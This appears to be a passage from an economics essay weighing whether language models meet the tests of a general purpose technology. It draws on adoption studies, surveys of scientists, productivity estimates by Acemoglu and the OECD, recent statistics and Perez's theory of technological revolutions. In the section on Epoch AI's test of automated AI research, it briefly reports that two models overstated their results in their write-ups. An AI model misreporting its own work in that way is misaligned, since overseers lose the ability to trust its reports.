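To pass the third test, language models must lead other industries to develop new products, processes or ways of organising work, and to develop more of them as the models improve. Those innovations must in turn make improving the models more worthwhile. A technology can spread widely and improve quickly but still fail this test if its customers go on doing much the same things as before.

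Users innovate when they use a language model to do something new, rather than to do an old task faster. A law firm that drafts its usual contracts in half the time has become more productive, much as a factory saved coal when it replaced its steam engine with one large electric motor. If the firm starts to recheck every client's old contracts whenever the law changes, which would previously have cost too much, it has created a new service. The boundary is blurry because the new service depends on the faster work, but it matters here because much of the published evidence on language models is about speed.

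### Products, processes and organisation

Baily and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument that generative AI leads its users to innovate. They judged the evidence for this stronger than the evidence of wide use, but weaker than the evidence of continuing improvement. They also concluded that generative AI is an invention of a method of invention, like the microscope. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI*, repeat both conclusions and expect a sustained gain in productivity. The OECD paper *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* is more tentative, but also finds early signs that generative AI leads to further innovation.

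Most of the new products that Baily and colleagues describe give people or machines a way to use a model. ChatGPT's chat window let people who couldn't program use language models. GitHub Copilot put one in programmers' usual software, and Nvidia's development tools help robot makers build AI into their machines. Other firms sell kits for building agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Technology companies made nearly all of these products. The software industry has therefore innovated around language models, but the theory requires many industries to do so.

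The best example of a new process comes from product design. In interviews by Saadi and Yang in 2023, designers described a shift from drawing several one-off designs to setting up a system that generates many valid ones. This changes the order of the work as well as its speed, since designers have to decide on materials, manufacturing methods and the product's basic structure much earlier so that the software can work from those decisions.

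The organisational examples are weaker. Baily and colleagues mention teams that draw on data from the whole company, better supply chains, and staff who spend less time on repetitive writing. Their source for these is a 2020 work by Iansiti and Lakhani, which predates ChatGPT and so can't show how firms responded to it.

They also studied four sectors. The table sorts some of their cases by whether they meet the test.

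| Sector | Reported change | New or faster? |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | Software turns conversations into clinical notes | Mostly faster paperwork |
| Health care | Developers adapt a standard for exchanging medical data so that AI can use it | New, and useful to many later products |
| Finance | JPMorgan Chase reports that contract-review software saved 360,000 hours | Faster, and dates from 2017 |
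| Information | Programmers write code more quickly with GitHub Copilot | Faster for programmers, though Copilot itself is a new product |
| Electricity | A research laboratory designs an interface to help control rooms balance supply and demand | New, but described by its designers |

The medical data standard is probably the most interesting case, because hospitals that can exchange records in a form AI can process make each later medical product cheaper to build. JPMorgan's software sped up an existing task, and it appeared in the year that researchers introduced the transformer, so it isn't evidence about whether large language models lead their users to innovate.

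### Patents, prompts and earnings calls

For the claim that generative AI makes research more efficient, Baily and colleagues offer three broader indicators.

Patents on AI are evidence of invention in AI. To show that language models lead their users to innovate, we would need patents on drugs, engines or packaging that inventors could not have developed without AI. The US Patent and Trademark Office's index of AI patents began to climb in 2018 and since 2019 has stayed 50 percent above its earlier level. Baily and colleagues connect the rise with the transformer, which appeared in 2017. But the office often takes about two years to grant a patent, so many of those it granted in 2018 must describe work from before the transformer. The index had also levelled off well before ChatGPT.

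Prompts, the requests that people send to a model, are better evidence because they record actual use. Anthropic matched millions of conversations with its Claude models to a government list of work tasks. By Baily and colleagues' figures, scientists account for 6.4 percent of prompts and 0.9 percent of employment, so their share of prompts is about seven times their share of employment. However, Anthropic inferred occupations from tasks, so a student's chemistry homework could count as a chemist's work.

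Only 0.9 percent of the prompts are for tasks that Baily and colleagues class as scientific discovery, and nearly half of those fall under a heading broad enough to include the analysis of business problems. About one prompt in 2,500 is for designing research projects. This suggests that people mostly use the models for the programming, writing and reading that surround discovery. The models could still contribute substantially to discovery itself, because a scientist may need only one good suggestion in a year.

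The remaining indicator comes from earnings calls, in which executives discuss their company's results with investors. Baily and colleagues counted companies that mentioned AI within ten words of terms such as "research" or "discover". The number rose suddenly to about 60 a quarter in 2023. The count would include a phrase like "our artificial intelligence research team", and executives had every reason to bring up AI that year. The two calls that Baily and colleagues quote differ greatly in their value as evidence. The publisher Wiley had used AI to expand its databases of chemical compounds, creating a new product for researchers in other industries. Cadence, which makes software for designing chips, was predicting that AI would transform biology in perhaps five years or more.

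These indicators are good evidence that researchers were interested in AI and used it, but not that they invented more as a result.

### What scientists report

Early versions of Baily and colleagues' paper cited what seemed to be much stronger evidence, a 2024 study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that purported to show that AI greatly accelerated the discovery of new materials. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the study's data or findings, according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025). Baily and colleagues removed the study from their paper and wrote that credible evidence on research efficiency was still needed.

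In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists and analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. On average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research, and many said AI had helped them draw on other fields.

There are several reasons to treat the study's results with caution. Google, which sells Gemini, employs many of the study's authors. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. People are also not very good at estimating how much time a tool saves them. Of the scientists who reported saving time, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output, which would be more than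 an hour and three quarters for someone who saved seven hours.

About 44 percent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. About 41 percent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, while about a quarter said theirs had shrunk.

Laboratory work can limit how much a language model speeds up research. Suppose a project takes four months of desk work (reading, planning and analysis) and six months in the laboratory. If a model halves the time spent on desk work, the project takes eight months, and a team that does one project at a time can do 25 percent more of them. Even if the desk work took no time at all, the team could finish at most two projects a year. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) similarly describes current research as faster tasks within a process that is still constrained.

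A backlog of untested hypotheses also makes faster ways to test them more valuable, so a general purpose technology should lead people to invent better laboratories. Progress has been slow so far. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that automation works mostly for some chemistry experiments and becomes much harder with animals. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. Factory owners took decades to rebuild around electric motors, so a slow start neither supports the theory nor counts strongly against it.

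In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. In a survey, 98 percent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it would help them finish research tasks faster. Finishing tasks faster is the less interesting kind of gain for the third test.

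But the scientists also used ChatGPT to choose what to work on. When exploring a new direction, they often asked the model to suggest something to investigate. Once they had a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the model to refine or criticise it. If the model's suggestions lead to experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, this use is much closer to innovation by users than a faster literature review is.

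Whether the suggestions are good is a separate question. Scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey reported a tilt towards safer questions. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) similarly found, in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, that AI tools in general help individual careers but narrow the range of topics that science covers. A method of invention that draws everyone towards the same problems could increase the number of papers while making surprising results less common.

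### Proteins and proofs

Tests of what the models can do are more impressive than most of the evidence on how people use them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory tests of proteins that its general-purpose models helped design. In one experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins intended to attach to five targets. Specialised models then supplied amino-acid sequences for these shapes and selected candidates for testing. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 percent) attached to their target, and at least one design attached to each target.

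*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares this with the 19 percent reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a model built for protein design. The comparison is only rough unless the two results came from equally difficult targets. GPT-6 did better at an easier problem, modifying proteins that already worked. When it redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that bind to their targets, 70 percent of the new versions still bound.

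Drug companies could already get designs from RFdiffusion, so the exact hit rate matters less here than whether a general model could come anywhere near RFdiffusion's performance, and one did. A biologist can describe the protein she wants in ordinary language, and the same model can write the analysis code and help plan the next experiment. General and specialised models also seem to make each other more useful. The first experiment needed specialised models, which fits Codreanu and colleagues' finding that working scientists use language models for coding, writing and general analysis, and narrower models for prediction and simulation.

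However, OpenAI produces the technology, so its experiment shows only what an application sector might do. We will know more when drug companies start projects they would otherwise have rejected. Mathematics has gone further. According to Hall, AI had solved a few open problems there by September 2026. Codreanu pointed out to Hall that anyone can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system.

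### Inventing without help

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models can invent things themselves. Researchers asked models to discover a new training technique and compared the results with a human-devised technique from a recent paper that the models had not seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, although their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. If the human method had raised a test score from 40 to 60, GPT-5.6 Sol would have raised it to 43 and Claude Fable 5 to 40.4. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are hard to interpret.

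Epoch AI chose a human method that had succeeded, which is an important limitation of the test because most human attempts to invent a training technique fail too. A fairer comparison would give ordinary researchers the same budget and the same few days. Still, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies. It found that agents make progress when success is easy to verify, but can't yet carry out research that includes deciding what would count as success.

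These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI already improves itself without people, but much weaker evidence against language models being a general purpose technology. Engineers and managers redesigned factories, and electric motors made their ideas worth trying. Similarly, a model that can't invent a training method alone could still help a researcher test five of her own in the time she once needed to test one.

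Epoch AI's result is more relevant to the claim about a method of invention. It suggests that the models have so far reduced the effort of research mainly by taking over its well-defined parts. If so, the gain depends on how much of a field's work is well defined, which is a lot in mathematics and programming and fairly little in ecology.

### Bresnahan's doubts

In work published in 2019 and 2024, which Baily and colleagues summarise, Bresnahan found that machine learning had made money mainly for internet companies such as Amazon, Google, Facebook and Netflix. They used it to match customers with products and to improve how people interact with their services. As late as spring 2018, he saw little use of it elsewhere.

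Bresnahan's explanation is that these companies hardly needed to innovate around the technology. They had been digital since their founding, so they already kept detailed data and made millions of automatic decisions. When Amazon began to forecast demand with machine learning in 2009, it could replace one piece of software with a better one. In other cases, internet companies used AI for tasks that nobody had done before. Either way, they did not have to restructure an existing organisation.

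An older company has a harder time connecting its data and software. Jeff Bezos once ordered Amazon's teams to share data and functions only through standard software interfaces. A manufacturer with forty years of incompatible databases could issue the same order, but might need most of a decade to carry it out. Bresnahan observed that the spread of AI slowed once the digital companies had adopted it. The rest of the economy lacked co-invention by users.

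This is a serious objection, but Bresnahan was writing mainly about earlier machine learning models, which firms usually had to train themselves. A language model comes already trained and can work with letters, reports and manuals as they are. A small law firm with no data scientists can start using one the day it buys a subscription.

Language models have made it much easier for firms to start using AI, but firms still have to do the work of reorganising around it. Someone has to give the model access to the right records, decide which of its mistakes matter, and work out who is responsible for them. Easy adoption may even hide a failure to reorganise, because a firm can report that it uses AI without having changed anything else.

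### Point solutions and redesigned systems

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb describe this difference in their 2022 book *Power and Prediction* as one between point solutions and system solutions. A point solution improves one existing decision or task without changing anything around it, while a system solution changes several connected decisions together. A bank that installs a better fraud check has adopted a point solution, because it can send the alerts to the same staff as before. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor was also a point solution, but laying out a factory around individual motors was a system solution.

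Firms start with point solutions because they are cheaper and less likely to upset anyone. A system solution may offer much more, but only if all its parts change. A hospital gains little from a faster diagnosis if the patient still waits three weeks for a doctor to explain it.

Radiology shows how far a sector can go with point solutions. About 30 percent of American radiologists already used some AI in 2020. By 2025, according to research that Baily and colleagues cite, generative AI had helped spread AI to every stage of the work, from predicting who will need a scan to checking image quality, drafting reports and processing insurance claims. Each of these uses can help without the others. But in an earlier experiment, radiologists who worked with AI diagnoses got disappointing results because they had trouble judging how far to trust them. Solving that problem may require a new division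 of labour between doctor and machine rather than another tool.

One of the few measurements of reorganisation comes from scientific teams. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) examined 117,211 papers published in *PLOS ONE* between 2018 and 2025. The journal makes authors state who did what, using 14 standard roles. Bianchini and Coroama grouped these roles into six activities, such as ideation, writing, and data and coding, and looked for changes after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

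They expected language models to let one person do work that used to need several. A biologist who can get statistical help from a model has less reason to involve a colleague in that part of the project. A model can also explain one person's code to another, so fewer people have to follow the project from stage to stage. Researchers would be able to do more kinds of work but would actually do fewer.

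The data are mostly consistent with this. By 2025 the share of a team that took part in ideation was 2.6 percentage points lower than in 2022, after adjusting for team size, field and experience. For a team of ten, that is about one fewer person contributing to ideation in every four papers. The share that took part in writing fell by 2.7 points after rising for years. Each author also contributed to slightly fewer activities, and authors' roles overlapped less.

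The changes came almost entirely from new teams. When exactly the same group of authors had published together before, Bianchini and Coroama found no significant departure from earlier trends in any of the six activities. Such groups had already settled who did what, and changing that would have meant renegotiating responsibilities and credit. A new team could divide the work with language models in mind. Similarly, factory owners could more easily plan a new building around electric motors than tear out working shafts and belts.

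The study has no comparison group of scientists without access to language models, so something else that changed after 2022 could be responsible for the shift. Its earlier trend also includes 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic disrupted collaboration. The shift also looks smaller over a longer period. The average author contributed to 3.22 activities in 2018–19 and 3.21 in 2024–25, so specialisation has so far mostly reversed a recent rise in that number.

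The difference between new and established teams is harder to attribute to other changes over the period, because both were working in the same years. But established teams wrote only about an eighth of the papers, so a small change among them would be harder to detect. The study also doesn't show that the reorganised teams did better science. The reorganisation is at most the beginning of a system solution, and nobody has measured its benefits.

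### Does users' innovation improve the models?

Chips are a clear precedent for the second half of the test, the feedback from users to producers. Nvidia originally designed its graphics processors for images. As AI developers became important customers, it adapted successive generations to neural networks in general from 2016 and to generative AI from 2022. The new chips made larger models practical, and those models increased demand for chips. But the AI developers are the users here, so this is better evidence that semiconductors are a general purpose technology than that language models are.

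Programming is the most likely place to find the same feedback for language models. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 37 percent of the Claude prompts that Baily and colleagues analyse, but 3.4 percent of American employment. Software companies have built editors, testing tools and agents around the models, and each becomes more valuable when a model makes fewer mistakes. An AI company that improves its model's coding can therefore expect more sales. Coding is also one of the areas where the models have improved fastest, as the theory predicts.

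The same fact has another explanation. Model developers can check code automatically, which makes it easy to train on, so models might have improved at coding just as quickly even if programmers had been indifferent customers. To separate the two explanations, economists would need to find an industry that pays a lot for better models but whose work is hard to check, and see whether developers found a way to serve it. Law and medicine are obvious candidates.

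A little direct evidence supports the first half of the test. In METR's pilot experiment, people with a better model did the same research task in a little over half the time, which is innovation complementarity at the scale of one task. But the task was to improve a model-training program, so the users were doing the same kind of work as the companies that produce the models. An equivalent experiment with engineers at a pump manufacturer would be more informative.

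## Why productivity gains may come late, and what the figures show so far

Even if users have started to innovate around language models, the benefits may take years to reach national productivity statistics. Electricity and computers both spread for a long time before productivity rose much. That history is a reason for patience, but it can also be used to excuse a lack of gains, because a technology that will never matter has no early effect on productivity either.

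### The dynamo and the computer

In 1987 Robert Solow wrote that people could see "the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American firms had bought many computers, yet productivity growth had slowed. Economists call this the Solow paradox.

The economic historian Paul David answered in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electricity had once posed the same puzzle. *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*, a summary of his argument on the history website HNN, reports that light bulbs were available by 1879 and that New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But in 1900 a careful observer would have found little sign that electricity was making businesses more efficient.

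The gains came about forty years after the first generating stations. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, compare total factor productivity growth in manufacturing in three countries:

| Country | Before the surge | Surge | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.2% a year, 1909–19 | 5.3%, 1919–29 | Just under 2%, 1929–37 |
| Japan | 2.2%, 1908–20 | 4.3%, 1920–30 | 2.2%, 1930–38 |
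| Britain | 0.6%, 1873–1913 | 1.9%, 1924–37 | |

At 5.3 percent a year, the same inputs produce about two thirds more after a decade.

American manufacturers had waited partly because it wasn't profitable to scrap factories that still worked. Power from the grid became much cheaper only after about 1914, when utilities built larger stations and connected them across whole regions. In the 1920s, when investment was high, firms built new factories around individual motors, and electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80 percent.

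Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main branches of American manufacturing, which suggests a shared cause. David linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of secondary motors, which drive individual machines or small groups of them.

The American labor market also changed as factories electrified. Mass immigration from Europe had stopped, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept their workers longer. David and Wright think the productivity surge was so large because the two changes coincided. British factories had caught up with American ones in electrification by the late 1930s, but Britain's productivity surge was much smaller. They suggest this was because British managers had less experience of high wages and British schools and training suited the new factories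 less well.

The comparison does help explain Solow's paradox. Computing equipment provided less than 2 percent of the services American firms got from their equipment in 1979, and about 14 percent by 1990, so computers were still a fairly small part of most businesses when Solow was writing. The personal computer also made it easy to do new things without reorganising existing work. Office workers produced better-looking documents and more reports, and many firms used powerful desktop machines as terminals for their old mainframes.

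A productivity boom arrived in the late 1990s and early 2000s but faded. Baily and colleagues point out that productivity growth has since been modest despite smartphones, cloud computing and mature machine learning, which should lower expectations of another boom.

David's argument shows only that weak early figures are compatible with a large later effect. David and Wright warned that a surge need not follow just because it may be too early to be disappointed in a technology. We also remember the dynamo because it succeeded, so a fair estimate of the odds of a later surge would have to include technologies that people once thought promising but that never produced the expected gains.

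### The productivity J-curve

David argued that most of the gain from electricity did not exist until factories reorganised. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) add in *The Productivity J-Curve* that some of the gain may already exist without statisticians counting it.

A firm that adopts a general purpose technology has to train staff, rewrite procedures and try out new ways of working. This is investment, because the firm gives up output now to produce more later. National accounts include a machine that a firm builds for itself in output, but if staff spend the same hours redesigning how orders move through the office, the accounts usually count the hours as an input and leave out the redesign.

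Suppose an economy uses the same labour and machines every year. Its true output rises from 100 to 102, but 5 of the 102 is redesign work that isn't counted, so measured output falls to 97. The table continues the example for two more years.

| Year | True output | Uncounted redesign | Measured output | True growth | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 102 | 5 | 97 | 2.0% | −3.0% |
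| 2 | 104 | 5 | 99 | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 106 | 0 | 106 | 1.9% | 7.1% |

In year 1 the statistics show a slump while the economy is improving. In year 2 people put as much effort into redesign as the year before, so measured growth is about right, although measured output is still too low. In year 3 they return to ordinary production and the statistics show a boom, even though nothing unusual has happened to true output.

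The general result follows from Solow's equation. Let U be uncounted investment and H the stock of know-how that it builds up. True output is then measured output plus U, and it depends on H as well as on capital and labour:

Y + U = A × F(K, L, H)

Take growth rates, subtract the contributions of capital and labour as before, and rearrange:

measured productivity growth ≈ true productivity growth − u × growth of U + h × growth of H

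Here u is uncounted investment and h is the income that the hidden know-how earns, both as shares of measured output. Early on, U grows quickly and there is little know-how to earn income, so measured productivity growth is too low. Later, U levels off while H contributes more and more to ordinary output. Statisticians can't observe H, so they credit its contribution to A, and measured growth is too high. The error first dips below zero and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J. Once U and H both stop growing, the error disappears, even if firms still spend a lot on redesign.

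Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to estimate investment that nobody records. If an extra dollar of computers tends to go with three extra dollars of stock-market value, they infer that investors are also paying for the training, software and better procedures that came with the computers. They estimate that the level of American total factor productivity was 11.3 percent above the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. Software accounted for much of the effect. The AI-related part was "small but growing" in these estimates, which predate ChatGPT.

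An adjustment of 15.9 percent is large, but it built up slowly, adding only about a third of a percentage point to growth each year between 2004 and 2017. Share prices can also mislead as a measure of hidden investment, because they may reflect expected monopoly profits or a bubble. The method would be especially hard to trust for AI companies now.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Other economists have tried to estimate the eventual gain directly. The best-known low estimate is Daron Acemoglu's, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It rests on a simple idea. If a task accounts for 1 percent of the economy's costs and becomes 14 percent cheaper, the whole economy saves about 0.14 percent. For AI, this gives:

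gain in total factor productivity = share of work affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu used the exposure estimates in *GPTs are GPTs* to estimate that AI could affect 19.9 percent of work, weighted by pay. He assumed that firms would find AI profitable for 23 percent of that work within ten years, a figure he took from a study of computer vision. AI would therefore affect about 4.6 percent of all work.

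He estimated the saving by averaging the results of two experiments, one with writers and one with customer-service staff, which gave a 27 percent reduction in labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percent a year. He lowered the estimate to 0.53 percent to allow for tasks that are harder to learn than those in the experiments.

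Each input now looks low. The extra software that was hypothetical in the 2023 exposure study now mostly exists, and with it 47 percent of tasks were exposed according to the human labels. The 23 percent figure came from a technology that firms usually had to pay to adapt, whereas a language model comes ready to use. Current models are also far better than those used in the experiments.

The table changes one input at a time, and each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it. The 50 percent figures are assumptions, because nobody has measured either quantity for the whole economy.

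| Inputs | Exposed | Profitable | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 19.9% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| More tasks exposed | 47% | 23% | 14.4% | 1.6% |
| Half of exposed tasks profitable | 47% | 50% | 14.4% | 3.4% |
| Labour saving of 50 percent | 47% | 50% | 26.8% | 6.3% |

The last row is nearly ten times Acemoglu's result and amounts to about 0.6 percent a year. It is a rough estimate, partly because the 47 percent counts every task equally while Acemoglu weighted tasks by pay. But it shows that his conclusion comes mainly from his assumptions about how much work firms will hand over to AI. With different assumptions, the same formula can give a much larger answer.

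Whatever its inputs, the formula counts only the savings on work that people already do. It leaves out a drug that nobody could previously make, and the work of a law firm that starts to recheck every old contract. It treats research only as a cost, so if AI halves the cost of a laboratory's analysis, the formula counts the money saved but not any additional discoveries.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this its main objection, arguing that letting more fields use computing-intensive research methods could by itself double productivity growth, and that Acemoglu dismisses such effects in a sentence. The doubling is speculative, but the objection is serious for anyone who thinks AI is a general purpose technology, because innovation by users is one of the defining tests and the formula excludes most of it. Acemoglu's figure is best read as an estimate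 of what AI would add if it were used only for point solutions.

### Higher estimates

Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adapted Acemoglu's approach and got much larger estimates. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in *Miracle or Myth?*, estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American total factor productivity growth. A later review, *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (2025), put the range at 0.3 to 0.7 points. This later range is roughly five to eleven times Acemoglu's rate, and its upper end is similar to the bottom row of the table above.

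For each sector, the OECD economists combine the gains found in experiments with the sector's exposure to AI and a forecast of adoption. They also account for industries using each other's output as inputs. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) describe slow, medium and fast adoption scenarios. The basic framework is the same as Acemoglu's, so the gap between the estimates comes mainly from disagreement about how many tasks AI will affect and how soon.

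*The impact of Artificial Intelligence on productivity, distribution and growth* (2024) raises the possibility of a new "Baumol disease", named after the economist William Baumol, in which gains in some industries may not add up to much in total. Suppose people want software and nursing in fixed proportions, and half of all workers start in each. If AI doubles productivity in software, the economy can produce a third more of both, since workers can move into nursing. A second doubling adds only 20 percent, and a third adds 11 percent. Each doubling helps less because a growing share of the workforce is in nursing, where productivity has not risen.

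For Europe the projections are lower. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in the most exposed large economies, such as the United States and Britain. In several other members of the G7, it expects gains up to 50 percent smaller. The difference comes from how many people work in fields such as finance and information services, and from how quickly firms are likely to adopt AI. (These figures are higher than those for total factor productivity partly because labour productivity also rises when firms invest more per worker.)

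### What the statistics show

American productivity is growing quite fast. Output per hour in businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). An annual rate shows how much productivity would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so the actual rise was about 0.9 percent. Quarterly growth varies a lot, so growth over a whole year is a steadier measure. Productivity rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

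Productivity growth differs greatly between industries. Manufacturing productivity rose at an annual rate of only 0.3 percent in the same quarter. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker in the information sector rose by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy. The averages since 2010 had been 7.7 percent for the sector and 1.2 percent for the economy.

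The information sector employs 1.8 percent of American workers, and the St. Louis Fed's figures imply that it produces about 7 percent of output. Its growth was six percentage points faster than usual, which would add about 0.4 points to growth in the whole economy. National growth was about one point above average, so on this rough calculation more than half of the improvement came from outside the sector.

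The sector's 13.7 percent gain may partly reflect the production of AI rather than its use, because the sector includes data processing and data centres, whose output grows when others buy AI services. A general purpose technology must also raise productivity among its users, and the manufacturing figures don't yet suggest that AI has done so there.

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on national productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI had spread. This timing is strong evidence that AI did not start the pickup, but weaker evidence about the past year, because AI could have kept growth high as earlier causes faded. Most of their analysis dates from June 2026, before the latest figures.

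Fed research described in International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) attributes much of the improvement to higher investment and heavier use of existing equipment and labour. A restaurant that fills its empty tables serves more meals per waiter without improving its methods. Higher investment is harder to separate from AI, since firms have spent enormous sums on data centres. Buying more equipment can raise output per hour, as Bob's excavator did, without raising total factor productivity.

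### What happens inside firms

The evidence from individual tasks is more encouraging. In studies cited by Baily and colleagues, an AI assistant made customer-service staff 14 percent more productive, and programmers using GitHub Copilot finished a coding task 56 percent faster. But in a 2025 McKinsey survey they also cite, 80 percent of firms using generative AI reported no tangible effect on company-wide earnings.

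These results are fairly easy to reconcile. A programmer who spends a quarter of her week writing code and starts doing it in half the time saves only an eighth of the week. Slower stages can still delay the product, as laboratory work does in science. Many of the large firms in McKinsey's survey did report lower costs in particular departments.

Earnings are also a poor measure of productivity. If every accounting firm uses AI to prepare tax returns in half the time, competition may push down the price, so customers benefit and profits stay the same. A firm can also earn more because it has less competition. A better test would compare output per hour in similar firms before and after they adopt the models.

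Executives increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), although AI's effect isn't clear in national data. Some of them have probably seen real savings that are too small or too recent to affect the totals. They also have a reason to credit AI with gains, because they need to justify expensive subscriptions.

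### Delayed or absent?

Small national effects are hard to detect. Suppose two fifths of workers use AI and each gets 2 percent more done, so that output rises by 0.8 percent. Spread over three years, that adds less than 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, and productivity growth often changes by more than that for unrelated reasons. The current figures are therefore evidence against a very large effect on users so far, but they vary too much to show whether there is a small effect or none.

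Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, expects that AI could significantly raise productivity over the "medium term", according to EconoTimes' *Fed Chair Warsh Says AI Could Boost US Economic Productivity* (2026). He may be right, but his forecast gives no date, so several more years of weak productivity figures would not contradict it.

The J-curve is easier to test because it requires firms to be spending money. In the equation, u times the growth of U is the yearly increase in uncounted investment as a share of output. To hide one percentage point of productivity growth every year, before any return on the hidden know-how, uncounted investment would have to rise by 1 percent of output every year. In an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, firms would have to spend roughly $300 billion more in the first year, and by the fifth year they would be spending $1.5 trillion a year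 more than at the start. Much of this would be wages for people who train staff and redesign work, so surveys of how employees spend their time could detect it. If the surveys found little, we would have to conclude that the weak productivity figures are roughly correct.

David's kind of delay could last longer, since firms may put off reorganising for decades. But economists can look for signs of it before the national figures improve. In the 1920s, the industries that electrified more tended to get more output from their capital, and David and Wright found that this relationship grew stronger over the decade. If language models are following the same path, firms that have reorganised around them should pull ahead of similar firms that have only bought subscriptions. The gap should then appear in more and more industries, including some that don't sell technology.

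Comparing firms that adopt AI early with other firms can mislead, because well-run firms may adopt AI sooner and would have grown faster anyway. Economists could reduce this bias by studying cases where firms get access to a tool at different times by chance, or where a company introduces it in some branches before others. The argument that gains are delayed would be hard to defend if many firms had finished reorganising and were still no more productive than the rest.

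## Whether AI begins a sixth revolution or continues the fifth

How long we should expect to wait for AI's gains also depends on where AI belongs in Perez's chronology. If AI has begun a sixth revolution, her pattern implies two or three decades of disruption, and probably a crash, before most people benefit. If AI is part of the fifth, the benefits are already overdue, and the main thing missing is political reform.

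Perez told Wladawsky-Berger that AI continues the fifth revolution, in ICT, when he asked her whether it was the start of a sixth. He met her in 2005, when she lectured at IBM, and has asked her several times since then when the ICT revolution would finally enter deployment. She has always answered that the necessary financial correction had not yet happened.

### Perez's argument

In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez argues from four premises:

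1. A technological revolution is a constellation of closely linked innovations, generally with a cheap input that every industry can use and a new infrastructure.
2. No single technology can be a revolution, however powerful it is.
3. AI depends on the internet, which depends on microprocessors and computers.
4. All of these technologies mechanise mental work, whereas earlier ones mechanised manual work.

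Perez concludes that AI belongs to the ICT revolution. The first stage of that revolution was microprocessors, computers and software, and the second was the internet and the globalisation it made possible. AI, robotics and the Internet of Things may be the third.

Perez expects AI to create new industries and to transform or eliminate many old ones, but she denies that this makes it a separate revolution.

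The first two premises are mostly matters of definition. Someone who believes in a sixth revolution can accept both and propose a larger constellation of technologies, such as language models, specialised chips, data centres, robots and new drugs. The disagreement is then about whether these technologies form a new group or extend the old one, so the conclusion depends mainly on the third and fourth premises.

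### Plastics, electricity and Bessemer steel

Perez supports her argument with three historical comparisons, of which she thinks the closest is with plastics and other synthetic materials. In the 1930s, midway through the age of mass production, the rich economies found uses for polystyrene, nylon and synthetic rubber. Like AI, these materials could be used for almost anything. They replaced natural materials in industries from textiles to construction, made packaging cheaper and encouraged people to throw things away. They also made many skills obsolete and ruined the economies of several countries that exported natural materials. Even so, they were part of the same revolution as oil and the car. Rita McGrath, a management scholar quoted on Perez's website, says that plastic didn't start that revolution but "made it ubiquitous in people's lives".

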